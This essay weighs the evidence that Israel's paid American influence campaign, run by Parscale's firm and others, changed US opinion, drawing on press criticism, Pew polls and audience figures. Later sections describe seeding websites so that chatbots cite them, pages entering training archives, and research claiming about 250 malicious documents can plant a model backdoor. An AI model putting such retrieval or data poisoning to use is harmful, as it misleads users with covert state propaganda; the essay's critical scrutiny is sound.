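Eichner's own argument is mostly about Washington. He wrote that the campaign had backfired because Trump administration officials came to suspect Israel of interfering in the debate over Iran, and because Vice President Vance then attacked the campaign in public. Vance's reaction to the paid influencers was "Go to hell". Eichner called it unusual and serious for a sitting vice president to accuse Israelis in this way.

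This is the best-supported part of the criticism, since Vance was reacting directly to reports of Parscale's payments. The campaign damaged Israel's relations with the administration, even if the suspicion about Iran was wrong. But that damage is little evidence of the campaign's effect on voters, because it could have persuaded some young conservatives while infuriating the vice president.

Ynet declared in the headline of a video report on 15 September that Israel had lost the battle for consciousness. This time it blamed poor organisation, saying the government had set up a ministry and closed it within months, left the top public diplomacy post empty for about two years, and responded only after the hostile account of the war had taken hold. These failures are good reasons to doubt that Israel could run a campaign well, but they don't show whether the messages it paid for in America changed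 anyone's mind.

### Jeffrey Kahn's case for spending the money differently

Jeffrey Kahn defended the spending in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel finally fights the information war*, an opinion article of 25 July. Kahn thinks Israel is right to spend serious money on American opinion and was wrong to treat the problem as a marketing job for agencies and consultants. The argument goes roughly as follows:

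1. Qatar, Iran, China and Russia have spent decades influencing the sources from which Americans learn about Israel.
2. Those sources shape how people interpret each new event, so rebutting a single accusation achieves little.
3. Israel therefore needs Americans to trust it, and a short campaign cannot buy trust.
4. Israel should build a lasting national effort, directed by the state, in place of a collection of commercial contracts.

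The first step in Kahn's argument is the weakest. Kahn illustrates it with a cartoon, credited to Kahn and ChatGPT, in which Americans drink from a fountain whose pipes those countries have been feeding. It is well documented that these governments spend money on influence, at least for Qatar. It is less clear how much of the fall in Israel's popularity they caused, and Kahn's argument requires that they caused a lot of it. Kahn explains that Qatar's money bought influence, even though Israel's cannot buy trust, because Qatar invested in universities, media and research institutions for decades. That explanation is coherent, but it also means that nobody should expect much from an Israeli campaign that was less than a year old.

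Kahn lists four failures, including the campaign's anonymity and its counting of impressions. The anonymity is a problem because people who discover that "Emma" works for a foreign government will probably trust that government less. Beth Surdut, for example, was sympathetic to Israel but put off by the texts.

Kahn complains that Israel measures how many people saw its content and not whether "legislation changed, a university acted" or an ally kept up its political support. These outcomes matter more, but they would be even harder to attribute to a campaign, because a vote in Congress has many causes. The criticism is also slightly unfair, because the contract, according to the Washington Examiner, provides for Israel to judge Clock Tower X by "sentiment movement", or change in opinion, among the people it reaches, as well as by impressions. Neither the firm nor the Foreign Ministry has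 published results showing whether opinions changed.

Kahn credits the campaign for its choice of audience and for recognising that people now learn about current affairs from AI. To support the choice of audience, he cites a Pew finding that 57% of Republicans aged 18 to 49 view Israel unfavourably, which does show that Parscale was targeting a group in which Israel had a problem.

### Whether policy, credibility or organisation is to blame

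The most substantial criticism in the Israeli press appeared in *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million* (2026), which The Times of Israel republished from JTA in April, three months before the Journal's article. This too was therefore largely a news agency's work. The headline also includes the phrase "experts say it won't work". The experts gave three different reasons, though two of the experts welcomed the money.

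Nicholas Cull of the University of Southern California and Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland blame policy. They argue that people judge a country mainly by what it does, and that messages can change how people see those actions only slightly. Cull pointed out that the US budget for Cold War public diplomacy peaked during the Vietnam War, and concluded that "all the money in the world won't help if the policy is wrong". Telhami sat on a US government advisory commission in 2005, when Washington was trying to repair its reputation among Muslims after the invasion of Iraq. He said the commission came to much the same conclusion.

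These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because governments tend to spend most on their image when it is at its worst. Big budgets and bad reputations will therefore go together whether or not the spending helps. America's reputation might have been worse without the spending. Telhami himself said that public diplomacy could help "on the margins" and affect a small percentage of people. One per cent of American adults is more than two million people. A campaign that changed that many minds would have achieved something, but the change would be hard to notice in a national poll.

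Israel Bachar, the Israeli consul general in Los Angeles, agreed that poor messaging was not the main cause but did not accept that policy was. He blamed "sociological changes in America that have nothing to do with us". He also defended the delegations that Israel flies in, saying that everyone who returns "understands better and is more supportive". Israel spent about $40 million on 400 delegations, or about $100,000 each. Bachar may be right, but people who accept an invitation from the Israeli government are probably already friendlier to Israel than average. To show that the trips changed their views, he would need to compare them with similar people who didn't go.

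Ilan Manor of Ben-Gurion University gave a second explanation, that people no longer believe the Israeli state. He said Israel's official accounts reached about a billion people before October 2023, so a lack of skill or equipment cannot be the problem. His claim differs from Cull's because people might still not believe the government even if it changed its policy. Distrust may also explain why a contractor would send texts from "Friends for Peace". People may be more receptive to a message that doesn't name a sponsor they distrust, until someone discloses the sponsor.

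The Times of Israel reported that Americans who post in support of Israel already routinely get replies accusing them of being paid agents, whether or not anyone pays them. If so, the campaign has hurt Israel's unpaid supporters. It is hard to say how much, because people made this accusation before Israel hired Parscale, and nobody seems to have counted how much more often they make it now.

The third explanation is bad organisation. Joanna Landau, who runs the branding nonprofit Vibe Israel, called the new budget "a long overdue course correction" but warned that no single body is in charge of Israel's message. She wrote that most of the money would go to the tools Israel had always used. Eytan Gilboa of Bar-Ilan University, who has argued for two decades that Israel spends too little, welcomed the larger sum and the decision to give it to the Foreign Ministry, but wondered whether even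 $730 million was enough. He was still pessimistic because he thinks Israel has already lost a generation of Americans.

Foreign Minister Sa'ar replied to the sceptics that Israel should fund this work as it funds "jets, bombs, and missile interceptors", because its opponents invest heavily and the threat is existential. High stakes would justify a large budget for public diplomacy if it works, but they are not evidence that it does.

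These experts were all speaking about hasbara in general, before Havas signed the $31.5 million contract, and were not assessing the results of Parscale's work.

### Amir Bogen on American indifference

Amir Bogen, a columnist who lives in the United States, wrote in Ynet on 10 August that most Americans are indifferent to Israel and care about the cost of living, their health insurance premiums and cuts to social services. In his view, the winning argument for Israel's opponents is therefore that American money should stay in America, which a voter can accept without having any opinion about Gaza.

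Bogen's example is Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Michigan even though AIPAC had spent heavily to help his opponent, Haley Stevens. El-Sayed accuses Israel of genocide. But when CNN asked him about military aid, he said he opposed unconditional military support for any country, including Egypt, which his parents emigrated from. He added that some Michigan communities have a median income of $14,000 a year and should be the first to benefit from their own taxes. Bogen tells Israeli readers that they may doubt El-Sayed's sincerity but still have to answer his argument.

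The column is about American aid, but if Bogen is right, a campaign video disputing the suffering in Gaza addresses an issue that most voters aren't asking about. Allyvia's articles about what the United States gains from the alliance would be more relevant, because they at least address the cost.

Bogen probably overstates Americans' indifference. Telhami's surveys found that a majority of young Americans think Israel is committing genocide and that the United States shares the blame. The two views are compatible if a minority cares a great deal about Israel and most people care very little but still give pollsters an opinion. Later events partly support Bogen. Al Jazeera reported on 24 November that some Americans on the right blamed Israel for drawing Trump into a war that had raised petrol prices. Trump had also announced, on the day of the midterm elections, that the United States would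 end its annual grant to Israel early.

### What the Pew polls can and cannot measure

The main evidence for failure is polling by the Pew Research Center. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of Israel, Netanyahu have turned more negative*, opinion of Israel among US adults changed as follows:

| Survey | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2022 | 55% | 42% |
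| Spring 2025 | 45% | 53% |
| 23–29 March 2026 | 37% | 60% |

The unfavourable share rose by seven points in the last year of this series, during which Israel hired Clock Tower X. Axios presented the rise as a "reality check" in its report on the chatbot project. The rise is a fair description of Israel's position but a poor test of the campaign.

The first problem is that there was no campaign for about half of the year between the last two surveys, because Clock Tower X did not register until September 2025. The firm had received at most about $15 million by the end of March, and the $31.5 million contract covers the months from April onwards. At least two-thirds of the "$45 million" was therefore for work after the poll.

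The second problem is that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, less than four weeks before Pew began interviewing. Severns and colleagues attributed the 60% figure to Israel's handling of its wars in Gaza and Iran, and the new war probably affected it. The share of Americans with no confidence in Netanyahu also rose from 52% to 59% over the same year. That suggests people were reacting to the Israeli government's decisions, but doesn't prove it.

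US opinion had also been declining long before Parscale's campaign, with unfavourable views rising by 11 points between 2022 and 2025. The rise then sped up from just under four points a year to seven, but the table does not show that the campaign made opinion worse. A fall in unfavourable views would not have shown that the campaign worked, either.

Pew's July poll would be more useful because it is more recent, but its questions covered the Israeli people and the Israeli government separately, while the March question was about Israel. The Jerusalem Post put the government's 69% unfavourable rating in the summary line of its article on the Journal's findings, next to the record spending on hasbara. Readers who remember the 60% from March may conclude that Israel lost another nine points in four months. No poll found that drop, and the two figures are not directly comparable because many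 people dislike a government more than they dislike the country.

The Quincy Institute makes the criticism most carefully. It calls the new tactics "insufficient to counter" the loss of support, which polls show, but doesn't claim the tactics had no effect.

### How many people the campaign reached

Audience figures offer some evidence of the campaign's effectiveness, since it can't persuade people it doesn't reach. The contract requires at least 50 million impressions a month. There are about 70 million Americans in Generation Z, so even if every one of those impressions went to a member of that group, the average member would see less than one a month. Clock Tower X may have far exceeded the minimum.

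Drop Site News reported on 28 July, in an investigation that the Quincy Institute also carried, that most of the websites averaged a few hundred unique visitors a month. Having few human readers is no great failure for sites written for chatbots. But the senders of the text messages offered recipients links to the same network of sites, so if millions of texts went out, very few recipients can have followed those links.

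Alternatively, the links may have led mainly to one or two busier sites, or to videos, though the Washington Examiner found in March that Clock Tower X's YouTube and Rumble channels had not attracted many viewers either. The texts could also have influenced people who read them without clicking. Still, this is the nearest thing to public evidence on how recipients responded, and it is not encouraging for the most expensive known part of the campaign.

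### Tests of the effect on chatbots

Journalists have tested the chatbot project more directly, and their results seem to conflict. Parscale's team told Axios in April that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to share data.

| Who tested | When (2026) | Sites | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Examiner | March | Clock Tower X's | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none |
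| Axios | April | Clock Tower X's | ChatGPT cited none |
| Drop Site News | July | Clock Tower X's | Perplexity and Copilot cited some |
| Politico | August | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it |
| Novara Media | August | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not cite it |

Axios queried ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites. That should have made the page easy to find, so the negative result is some evidence, but a single search proves little. The Examiner tried prompts on three chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the paper that Claude uses other companies' tools to search the web and that its results can vary from one moment to the next. A chatbot may therefore cite a site that it left out of an earlier answer.

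Three months later, Drop Site did find chatbots citing Parscale's sites. It asked Perplexity whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its first source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Drop Site then asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli influence effort, but Perplexity and Copilot, the two that had cited the network, did not.

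The sites may have become easier to find between April and July as the network grew. Or the results may differ because Drop Site's published successes came from chatbots that Axios and the Examiner had not tried. Nobody has put the same questions to the same chatbots in both months.

Drop Site also analysed training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed its work concluded that the effort "is working". Its article also says that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to receive manipulated answers. That seems too strong, because tens of millions is roughly how many people use chatbots, and only some of them ask about Israel. The Perplexity example also doesn't show that Allyvia changed the answer. Many American officials and think tanks favour military cooperation with Israel, so Perplexity might well have answered "Yes" anyway.

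Separately, Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026), an article in a Bosnian daily, reports that pages from the network had entered Common Crawl, a free web archive that many AI developers use to train their models. Pages in the archive may end up in a model's training data, but developers filter the archive, and a few hundred articles are a tiny part of it. Drop Site pointed to research suggesting that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden reaction to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Planting a backdoor is different from changing a model's general answers about Gaza, where the articles would compete with a vast amount of other writing.

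### The Hanover Institute

The August tests concerned a different project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that the contractor Piro created for Israel on a budget of $100,000. According to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), a Ynet summary of an investigation by The Guardian, the institute has no address, no named researchers and apparently no legal existence. It published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, between 6 and 14 August. Most of the titles are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

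Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited these reports in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) described the test to Israeli readers and correctly explained that getting a chatbot to cite a page is not the same as retraining it. *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, published by Politis in Cyprus, adds that Politico's questions were neutral. The result is therefore more impressive than if Politico had borrowed the site's language. The article also reports Politico's warning that the test did not show any influence on the chatbots' answers overall.

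Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none of which used Hanover as a source. Novara, a left-wing British outlet, also wrote that Piro had run the successful tests. This is almost certainly an error, since Calcalist and Politis both credit those tests to Politico. The attribution matters because a contractor's test of its own product would deserve much less trust.

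Both results can be correct. Chatbots' answers vary with the wording and from day to day, and the companies may have begun excluding the site after Politico wrote about it. The tests show that chatbots sometimes cite Israeli government material, which is an achievement for the contractors and which other people can reasonably worry about. They also suggest that getting such material cited can be cheap. Hanover's reports cost about $800 each if the whole budget went on those 124, and they apparently appeared in chatbots' answers within weeks.

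Wullman reports in the summary line that critics think the strategy may shape chatbots' answers even as Israel's standing with Americans continues to fall. That is possible, because the project can affect public opinion only if a chatbot finds the page, the page changes the answer, and the answer changes what the reader thinks. Nearly all the published tests measure whether chatbots find the pages.

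### What would count as evidence

The campaign would have needed a comparison group to be a real "experiment", the word the Journal used in its headline. Sparkfire could easily have arranged one for the text messages by setting aside a random part of its list of phone numbers before sending anything. A few weeks after it texted the rest, an independent pollster could have asked people in both groups the same questions about Israel, without mentioning the texts. Because chance would have decided who received a message, the war with Iran and other news would have affected both groups equally. Any difference larger than chance would explain would be the effect of the texts.

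The pollster would have to include everyone in the first group, even people who never replied. People who reply to a stranger's text about Israel are unusual, and those who keep the conversation going are even more so. If Clock Tower X measures "sentiment movement" only among people who stay in touch, its figures could look good simply because annoyed recipients have stopped replying.

The groups would also have to be large. Suppose that one recipient in ten replies, and that the conversation wins over one in ten of those. The unfavourable share among all recipients then falls by one percentage point. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about

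n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share with an unfavourable view and d is the difference to be detected. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.01, that comes to nearly 38,000 people in each group. For a two-point effect it would be about 9,400. These are big surveys, but a programme that sends millions of texts could supply enough people. An ordinary national poll of a few thousand could not detect effects of this size even if nothing else had happened that year.

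Testing the advertising would need a slightly different design, with the advertisements running in some randomly chosen cities and not in others. For chatbots, a tester could write a fixed list of questions without looking at the sites, ask each one many times, and then repeat them with the Israeli sites blocked from the search results. If the answers stayed the same, that would suggest the cited sites had little effect on them. If the answers became less favourable to Israel, that would be much better evidence of influence than any test so far.

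No such experiment has come to light. Israel kept buying the firms' services, which is the closest thing to a verdict from the client. Havas tripled Clock Tower X's monthly rate in June, more than two months after the Pew survey. According to the Al Jazeera report that cites the Quincy Institute, filings of 28 October listed another American firm, Starboard, as a contractor for LDRS Group, an Israeli company acting for the state. The Foreign Ministry may have seen good results, but a government alarmed by the polls and with money to spend would have done the same. The monthly sentiment reports required by Parscale's contract might show which explanation is right, and the ministry could publish them.
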